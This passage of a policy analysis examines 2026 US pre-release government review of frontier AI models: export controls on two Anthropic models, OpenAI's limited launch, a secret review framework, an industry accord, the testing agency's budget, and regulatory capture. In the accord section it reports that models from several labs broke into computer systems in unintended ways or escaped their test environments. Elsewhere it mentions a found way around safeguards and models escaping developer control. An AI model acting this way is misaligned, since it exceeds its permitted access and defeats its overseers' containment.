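Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to restrict two models. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad, and they can also cover sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

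Fable 5 was the general-purpose product, built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity model. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The controls came after an American company warned that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to public reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also competes with it.

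In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the administration's account in testimony to a House committee. He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was necessary.

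Mayer Brown's lawyers considered the action unprecedented in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One of the letter's legal grounds concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreign nationals from every country.

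The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to DW. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests.

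Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Anthropic believed the directive did not follow such a process. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department has since withdrawn the controls, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

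On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners". The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and the government had asked it to start with a limited preview. OpenAI had also told the government who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to launch the model to everyone (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

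On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. OpenAI released it the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The company had described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

The preview resembled the partner stage in the June order, but the agencies had not yet finished the framework. OpenAI described a request rather than a requirement, and it cited no legal power that would have let the government stop a wider launch.

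Google said on July 21 that it too had shared a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, with the government before release, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

### Is the review really voluntary?

No published rule requires a lab to submit a model, and the June order sets no penalty for declining. Levi and colleagues think that a company that declines may still be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, federal cybersecurity help or early access to other companies' models as a trusted partner.

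Kessler's testimony suggests that refusing could have much more serious consequences. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next frontier lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. This is the most direct evidence that the administration sees export controls as a way to encourage participation.

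The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, argues that the controls on Anthropic turned the framework into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

The Anthropic case is weaker evidence of compulsion than these critics suggest. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, and the government imposed the controls after a reported flaw in models already on the market. There is no public evidence that it did so because Anthropic had refused a review. But the case does show that taking part in voluntary testing does not protect a lab from compulsory controls. If CAISI's work informed the June 12 letter, as Kessler implied, a lab that agrees to testing may be helping the government build a case for restricting its models.

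The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence of pressure. Altman made clear that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch. OpenAI could have refused the government's request, but the Commerce Department had just put its main competitor's best models under export controls, which were still in force when the request came.

The government's role in choosing trusted partners also seems to have gone beyond the collaboration described in the order. In July, sources told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The labs had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak, but now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

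A leading lab can legally refuse a review, but refusing is commercially risky. A smaller developer whose models fall well below the threshold can ignore the process, because the government is unlikely to ask for them.

### What is known about the August framework?

The White House said it completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented the framework to a larger group of companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. The companies have therefore had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so the details reported in the press may be incomplete or slightly wrong.

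Accounts differ on which companies attended the meeting. Forlini's sources named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that various smaller companies also attended. Nolan adds Google, but one of her sources said that only a handful of companies attended. According to The Next Web, the news site Semafor reported that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Possibly a few smaller companies attended but most did not.

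The next table compares the order's text with the reported contents of the framework. Most of the reported details come from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Nolan.

| | June order (published) | August framework (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold on a classified test of cyber capabilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
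| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Responsible officials | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, with the model as close to launch-ready as possible |
| Protection of the model | Security and confidentiality rules, without details | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
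| Trusted partners | The government and the developer select them together | Names and criteria unknown |
| Public reporting of incidents | Not mentioned | No process |

When the agencies test a model that is almost ready for launch, they learn what customers will receive. But the lab has less time to fix a fault, and the 30 days are more likely to delay the launch than if the agencies had tested an earlier version.

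The limits on employees' access could burden a lab more. Axios does not specify whose employees they apply to, but Nolan thinks they include the developer's own staff. If so, a lab could be largely unable to use its best model for up to a month, including for its own research. Such a rule would also address a common criticism of model reviews, that they don't cover how labs use a model before releasing it.

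### The exemption for open-weight models

Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that the exemption applies to open models in general, not only to American ones. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

The June order does not require this exemption. Under its text, an open-weight model that passed the NSA's threshold would be a covered frontier model. In early August, officials told companies that they might include open-weight models later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Daily Signal). Meanwhile, companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

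The exemption is hard to defend as a security measure. The case for review before release is stronger for a dangerous open-weight model than for an equally dangerous closed one, because a lab can suspend a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall open weights. The House committees reported that an open-weight model from Z.ai could build complete cyberattacks, which suggests that dangerous open-weight models may already exist.

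Including open-weight models in the framework might change little in practice, because many of the strongest come from China. Chinese developers would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and a voluntary framework could not make them. The open-weight exemption matters more for American developers such as Reflection. It spares them a review, but it may also leave them without the government's implicit approval.

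### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use. A separate internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

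The internal controls should also prevent models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had done this or otherwise escaped their test environments.

None of the four layers involves a government tester, so the accord resembles the 2023 commitments more than CAISI's agreements, although it is more specific about how a company should check its own work. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards.

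### Who takes part?

Three American schemes have public lists of participants: the 2023 commitments, the CAISI agreements and the September accord. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in all three. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord and have no announced agreement with CAISI. Cohere and Inflection signed the 2023 commitments but are not on the later lists. Mistral, Reflection and the Chinese developers are on none of the three lists.

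The White House has not published a list of participants in the August framework, so they are harder to identify. It had not published the framework itself by September 10, according to CBS News, and the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it. It is unclear whether the White House has released the framework since, or whether any other developer has signed an agreement with CAISI since May.

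| Scheme | What companies agree to | Known participants |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | Testing before release, security measures, labels on AI-generated content, sharing information about risks | July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Agreements with CAISI or its predecessor, 2024 and May 2026 | Government tests before and after release | 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI. 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
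| UK AI Security Institute | Government tests, including before release | Microsoft has signed an agreement; the institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| June order and August framework, 2026 | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No public list; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI reportedly attended the August briefing |
| September accord, 2026 | Internal controls, internal and external audits, board oversight | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

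## Why do so few smaller firms take part?

The August framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, and no smaller developer is publicly known to have built one. That probably explains why smaller developers are missing from it, but not why they are missing from CAISI's testing agreements, the first of which came two years before the framework. CAISI has little money and few staff, so it has reason to start with the largest labs, but there is no public record of it turning a smaller developer away.

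### What does "underrepresented" mean?

Smaller firms are underrepresented if their share of the participants is smaller than their share of those that could have taken part. Whether this is the case depends on whether one counts firms or models.

Smaller developers are underrepresented among the firms that take part. At least two signed the 2023 White House commitments, but none has a known agreement with CAISI, and none signed the September accord.

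According to the Stanford index, US developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and 38 of them came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If a scheme tested every notable American model, about two-thirds of its work would therefore be on these three companies' models. Fewer models meet the threshold in the June order. The four models that the government is publicly known to have restricted or seen early since June all came from the same three companies.

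The absence of smaller developers is only weak evidence of bias, because there are so few participants. Suppose six developers had qualifying models, one of the six was small, and five took part. If those five were chosen at random, the small one would be missing one time in six. The White House has not published a list of covered models, so outsiders can't work out how many smaller developers to expect among the participants.

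### Are their models below the threshold?

The threshold seems high enough to leave out some frontier labs. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that people familiar with the framework expected it to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit anything. If Meta's models fall below the threshold, those of a company with a hundredth of Meta's compute probably do too.

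Test results support this. Mistral's and Reflection's models did far worse than the leading developers' models on Amazon's private software tasks. Those tasks measure programming, which draws on many of the same skills as the hacking measured by the government's benchmark. In cybersecurity, even the best open-weight model is more than half a year behind the leaders, and most smaller developers are probably further behind.

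How long this explanation holds depends on whether the threshold moves. If the agencies fixed it at the level of the best model in June 2026, a developer seven months behind would reach it in January 2027. But if "state-of-the-art" means within three months of the leader, the same developer would qualify only if it narrowed the gap to three months. The June order, which uses a score on a classified benchmark, seems closer to a fixed threshold, while the reported wording of the August framework seems closer to a moving one. A moving threshold would keep smaller developers out even after their models became as dangerous as those the government reviewed in 2026.

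The threshold does not account for CAISI's agreements. Microsoft has one without being on Epoch AI's list of frontier labs.

### Were they invited?

Attendance figures for the August 4 briefing help reconcile the conflicting accounts of it. SmarterX, a company that publishes AI news and analysis, reports that roughly a dozen companies attended. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, says more than ten did. Both name only the six large companies already known to have attended. About half of the companies therefore remain unidentified, and the smaller ones that Forlini's sources mentioned could have been among them.

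Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally excluded smaller companies, which leaves room for a few exceptions but not many. The handful of companies that one of Nolan's sources described may have attended just one of several staff-level meetings that Axios reported that day. Some of these unidentified companies could also be cloud or cybersecurity firms rather than developers.

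At least one smaller developer, Reflection, had heard about the plan well before the August briefing. On May 19, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection on the coming executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information. It is unknown whether Reflection also attended the August briefing.

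A firm's size may have mattered more than its openness. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models, and its staff took part in the August meetings. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary the week before. A start-up with the same interest in open weights is unlikely to get that access.

Developers who were not at the briefing have said little in public. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worry about customers turning to closed models that look "government-approved", but she doesn't name any of the labs. The most visible protest was a letter from more than 25 advocacy groups asking the White House to publish the framework. No developer has publicly said that it asked for a review and was refused.

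Secrecy creates a practical problem for a developer that wants to join. Axios reports that only companies in the process will see the details, so a developer can't find out what joining involves until it has joined. The Next Web points out that a company that knows the requirements in advance can build for them, while others have to guess. Even an invitation may not help much, since Mitchell's sources said some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance.

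There is good evidence that the White House briefed few smaller developers. It is less clear that this kept any of them out of the review, because most had no qualifying model to submit. The lack of a briefing will matter more if one of them builds such a model without having had a chance to prepare.

### What does taking part cost?

Many of the costs of taking part depend little on a developer's size. Before the details leaked, Axios expected the framework to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A developer needs lawyers to agree the terms, engineers to set up the model and answer the testers' questions, and security staff to keep the access logs. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, which employees without security clearances probably couldn't attend.

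Nobody has published what all this costs, but a rough calculation shows how unequal the burden could be. IFP, a Washington think tank, assumes that a technical expert in government costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, a team of eight would cost $2.8 million a year, which is 2.8 per cent of the budget of a firm that spends $100 million a year, but about 0.004 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue if its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is typical. Experts at a private lab would cost more, and a developer might need fewer than eight, but the burden would still be proportionally much heavier for the smaller firm.

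Waiting has a cost too. A firm that spends $100 million a year spends

$100 million × 30/365 = $8.2 million

during a 30-day review. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days, which would have cost the same firm $3.6 million. These sums are not pure loss. Researchers can work on the next model during the review, and the chips can do other work. But if the framework limits employees' access to the model under review, as Axios reported, a company with only one good model may have little useful work to give them.

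During a 30-day review, Anthropic would spend about $3.3 billion on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate, but it would also earn about $5.5 billion from its existing models. A start-up waiting to launch its first product would spend the same share of its annual spending and might earn nothing. If the start-up had $150 million in the bank, enough to operate for 18 months without revenue, the review would use up one of those months, which would be unwelcome but rarely fatal.

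A delay costs the leader more in dollars than it costs a smaller firm. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by a tenth, a 30-day delay would postpone about $550 million of revenue, or 0.8 per cent of a year's total. Some of those sales would be lost permanently if rivals were catching up in the meantime. A large lab can easily afford reviews, but it still has a strong reason to want them to be short.

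FedRAMP, the US government's security approval for cloud services, is an older scheme with such costs. A cloud company that wants federal customers has to document its security controls, pay for an independent assessment and accept continued monitoring. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. A cost of $1 million would be 10 per cent of annual sales for a supplier that sells $10 million a year, but 0.01 per cent for one that sells $10 billion.

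FedRAMP suppliers also usually needed a federal agency to sponsor them, so a small company that was ready to pay could still be unable to apply. In March 2025, the programme's managers began a reform, FedRAMP 20x, that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. Its first pilot let suppliers of low-risk services apply without a sponsor. The managers evidently thought the old process was keeping suppliers out.

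The comparison with FedRAMP is limited because FedRAMP examines how a company runs a service, while a model review examines what the model can do. A model review also promises no contracts, so a smaller developer would have less reason to pay for one than for a FedRAMP approval that opens a large market. Fixed costs are a plausible deterrent, but they remain the least well-documented explanation, since no bill has been published and no developer has said it stayed away because of the expense.

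### Do open-weight models fit the process?

The August framework exempts open-weight models, which excludes most smaller developers, whatever their models can do. The exemption also leaves these developers unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily and, as Nolan reports, what a submission would mean in practice.

An open-weight model can still be reviewed before release. Until the developer publishes the weights, the model is as private as a closed one, so the agencies could test it for 30 days in the same way. Trusted partners could then try it through an interface, but a partner that received the weights could leak them. It is also unclear who should submit a modified version. Anysphere, for instance, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot base model, so it knew the finished product best but had not done the original training.

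A list of CAISI's agreements understates how much attention the government pays to open-weight developers. CAISI needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, or a closed model without its safeguards, but it can download a published open-weight model without asking anyone, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Without an agreement, however, these developers miss testing before release, when they could still act on the results.

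The exemption is the best-documented of the five explanations, since several news organisations reported it independently, though it may be temporary.

### Does CAISI have enough testers?

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the total closer to $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The British AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's annual allocation, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

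CAISI's headcount is not public, and NIST's careers page says only that its teams are small. IFP's cost assumptions allow a rough estimate. IFP adds 10 per cent to staff costs for other overheads, and then 18 per cent for contractors and compute. On those terms, $15 million would pay for

$15 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18 × $350,000) ≈ 33 people,

and $10 million would pay for 22. The true number could be higher if many staff earn less than IFP assumes or if other agencies lend people.

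Such a small group has to choose what to test. If each review took ten people 30 days, 33 people could do three at a time, or about 36 a year. That is fewer than the 59 notable American models released in 2025, and it would leave nobody to write new tests or examine Chinese models. The testers therefore have good reason to start with models that are both highly capable and widely used.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. ABC News reports that CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

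In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The administration has also renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the agency as small but with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

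Larger budgets are under discussion:

| Source of the figure | Annual funding |
|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10 million |
| House bill to give CAISI a basis in law | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal CAISI | $26 million |
| President's request for the 2027 fiscal year | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a CAISI able to do all its assigned work | $84 million |
| Estimate by Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | close to $100 million |

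The Institute for Progress describes a minimal version of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that would have limited ability to work with industry. This suggests that even the 2027 budget request would leave CAISI little time for smaller developers.

There is strong evidence that CAISI is short of staff and money, but it is harder to say whether the shortage explains which firms take part. CAISI went from two known agreements to five with the same $10 million appropriation, and all three new partners were large companies. This could be because CAISI ranks developers by importance, or because it signs with whoever has the staff to negotiate. CAISI's capacity matters less for the August framework, because officials from several agencies carry out those reviews.

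### What happened when the EU let anyone sign?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has attracted many smaller companies. It is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Any provider of a general-purpose model can join by emailing a signed form, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In September 2026 the code had 21 full signatories, and xAI had signed one chapter. By a rough count, 13 of the 21 were smaller companies, including Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Pleias and Black Forest Labs, which is best known for image models.

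The number of small signatories has fallen since April 2026, when the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories, about 20 of them small. Eight very small firms then disappeared from the list and one joined. It is unclear why the eight left, and some of them may never have trained a general-purpose model. Company size does not predict refusals well. Meta declined to sign in 2025 because it thought the code restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025).

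Small companies have more reason to sign the EU's code of practice than to join a voluntary review in the United States. The AI Act binds them whether or not they sign, and the Commission says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, so signing can save a small company money. An American developer that skips a voluntary review doesn't have to meet a legal duty another way, so taking part only adds to its work.

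Most small signatories also have little to do under the code. They document their models on a standard form supplied with the transparency chapter, and the copyright chapter requires them to have a policy. Only the safety and security chapter deals with severe risks, as the American reviews do, and it applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Aleph Alpha planned to sign only the other two chapters. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, connects this with the company's move from building frontier models to adapting AI for businesses.

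A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, has a similar mix of signatories. The European Commission says about half are small and new companies. Meta also signed this time.

The European codes show that smaller companies will join a voluntary scheme when it is open, cheap and useful to them. Because the codes have all three features, it is unclear which matters most. The codes also provide little evidence on whether small companies would accept a month of government testing. Aleph Alpha's choice suggests that a company without a frontier model sees no reason to take on obligations written for frontier models.

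A smaller developer with a closed model above the American threshold would be a much better test. Neither the threshold nor the open-weight exemption would keep it out, so if it didn't take part, the reason would have to be cost, a lack of testers or the lack of an invitation. If the government invited it and it declined, the most likely reason would be cost. If it asked for a review and waited months for an answer, the reason would be the agencies' capacity or priorities.

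## Does government review protect the largest labs?

Government review has so far done more direct harm to the leading labs than to their smaller rivals. It exempts open-weight and less capable models, while official intervention has temporarily taken two of Anthropic's models off the market and delayed one of OpenAI's. The argument that review protects the leaders depends mostly on what happens in the future, when a smaller developer reaches the threshold for review or when Congress turns a voluntary procedure that the leaders know well into law.

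### Regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the firms it ought to restrain. The best-known account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Politicians supply it in return for votes and money. The firms tend to get their way because each has far more at stake than any one customer. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses $10 and probably never hears of the rule, while each firm gains $200 million and can afford many lobbyists.

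Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits and farmers wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had many trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances, on which trucks were not yet serious competitors. The limits also depended on the quality of the roads, so lobbying did not fully explain them.

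Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a narrower mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can gain from a cost that falls on its whole industry, itself included, if the cost falls harder on its competitors. The competitors then charge more or sell less, and the market price goes up. The firm comes out ahead if

rise in the market price > rise in its own cost per unit.

Suppose a testing rule costs a large lab 1 cent per million tokens and its smaller rivals 10 cents. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by 4 cents, the large lab earns 3 cents more on every million tokens and may also win some of its rivals' customers. If the rule covers only the large lab, the lab's costs still rise by 1 cent but the price hardly moves, so the lab earns less.

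Critics of AI review tend to use "regulatory capture" for both rules that raise small firms' costs and regulators who serve the firms they oversee, but either can occur without the other. An honest regulator may write a rule that raises small firms' costs by accident. Those costs need not rise under a captured regulator, which may choose not to regulate any firm.

### How review could help the leaders

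Early knowledge of the August framework gives the leading labs time to prepare. They can build the required access logs and high-security storage while they train a model, whereas a developer that learns the rules only on joining has to build them after its model is finished. If the work took three months, the better-informed lab could launch an equally good model three months sooner. This advantage would matter most if Congress based legislation on the framework, since the leading labs would already have working systems and experienced staff.

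The largest labs could also influence the tests. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation under which CAISI would develop its testing methods with the labs. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the government could instead run the tests on its own if it acquired what it now lacks: access to the models, the latest methods and the labs' talent. Khan also warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology.

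A lab could benefit without cheating, because its engineers might suggest tasks like the ones they already use in-house. The resulting test could be sensible and still suit their own systems better than a newcomer's. The government's hacking benchmark creates a different incentive, because a high score brings more scrutiny. A lab that wanted to game it would look for a test on which its own models seemed harmless. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether any lab has influenced it.

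A lab might also benefit from having a say in choosing trusted partners, because it could propose its best customers. A bank that has spent weeks repairing its systems with a new model has already done part of the work of adopting it. In its *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the framework, the non-profit Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way to become partners. But a lab can't reward its customers with places on the list if officials control it, as they reportedly did by July.

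Buyers' preference for government-tested models may matter most, because a manager who chooses one has a better excuse if something goes wrong. The review gives customers little legal protection, though. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the June order provides no safe harbour, or legal protection for firms that follow a set procedure. Purchasing rules could make the preference much stronger. OpenAI's blueprint includes what Khan calls a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to its safety requirements. Developers outside the scheme would then lose government sales, however good their models were.

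### The coalition letter and the lawsuit

On September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations signed a letter asking President Trump to publish the August framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour small government, to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could distort the market, "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

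The letter is hard to dismiss as partisan because the coalition behind it is broad, but it is weak evidence about competition. The argument about competition takes up one short paragraph, and the signatories name no developer that has lost a sale or given up on a model. Most of the letter concerns public accountability and Congress's need to know how the administration reviews models before Congress legislates.

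The Next Web suggests a good reason for secrecy: attackers could learn from a published framework what the government checks. Its complaint that the coalition ignores this argument is a little unfair, because the signatories accept that officials may have to withhold some portions for national security. They want officials to publish the standards, structure and operational details. A developer that knows it must set aside 30 days and keep access logs can prepare for a review without seeing any test questions.

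Protect Democracy had already sued four agencies for faster handling of its Freedom of Information Act request for the framework. It made the request on August 7 and filed the suit in Washington on September 1. The defendants are the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Protect Democracy is seeking the text, the names and terms of the participants, the legal basis, and the criteria for granting early access, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It argues that delay would defeat the purpose of the request, because the labs release new models every few weeks or months and each release may involve decisions that outsiders cannot check.

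The names and criteria would be the most useful evidence of the effect on competition. If they showed that officials had turned away smaller developers with qualifying models, the case that review protects the largest labs would be much stronger. If no such developer had applied, secrecy would still be a problem for public accountability, but would be hard to blame for today's market shares.

An unnamed White House official, quoted in Protect Democracy's filing, defended the secrecy by saying that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. This does not answer the competition charge, and the administration seems to have made no detailed reply to that charge. Its policy partly answers it, since the June order disclaims any licensing requirement and the framework leaves open-weight models alone.

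Protect Democracy also fears favouritism by the government. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, it argues that the administration has used its regulatory power to set companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. That would be close to the reverse of capture, because officials would be controlling the firms. Such a system might help a leading lab one month and hurt it the next.

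### How review has hurt the leaders

The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 kept Anthropic's best models from the public for 19 days. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was about $12 billion, or $132 million a day. If the suspension cost it a tenth of its sales while it lasted, the loss was about

$132 million × 0.10 × 19 = $250 million.

The true figure could be much lower, because some customers will have switched to an older Claude model. The 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 is a closer example of the burden of voluntary review, because it did not involve export controls. No smaller developer is publicly known to have faced anything similar.

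The August framework exempts most rivals, so it mainly raises the leaders' costs and does not meet Salop and Scheffman's condition. The leaders could still gain if customers paid enough extra for reviewed models to more than cover the cost of the delays.

Delays may also help followers catch up. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed models on one index. If a review held back every closed model by 30 days and the followers kept to their timetable, the gap would shrink to 63 days. But followers that train on the leaders' outputs can't start until they have access to the leaders' models. If they too started 30 days later, the gap would stay at 93 days. Delays therefore help followers less the more they rely on distillation.

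Some buyers may come to prefer models that the government has less power over. According to Protect Democracy, the June directive led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide within ninety minutes. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers would not lose it that suddenly, even if the developer stopped offering it. A business that has built its product on one model could value that security more than a government test.

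The labs' complaints about the export controls and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 do not rule out capture, since a firm can dislike how officials apply a rule and still benefit from the rule. But on the record so far, the direct effects of review have favoured the leaders' competitors. Officials could change that fairly easily by bringing open-weight models into the framework or lowering the threshold.

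### What the labs propose instead

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for mandatory rules. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. OpenAI says that such rules should reduce risk without "locking today's industry structure into law". Khan considers this protection "asserted rather than engineered", because the evaluation and audits would still be a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier. The burden on start-ups would depend on where Congress set the threshold for coverage and who paid for the reviews.

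Anthropic responds to the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that fair institutions can spread power. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, an Anthropic author compares them with courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. The author adds that the company tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give small ones an advantage.

A leaked draft bill has made that reply less convincing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft Anthropic gave to congressional offices. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.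 Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by two members of Congress. Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected this defense, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had said it would revise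 the text.

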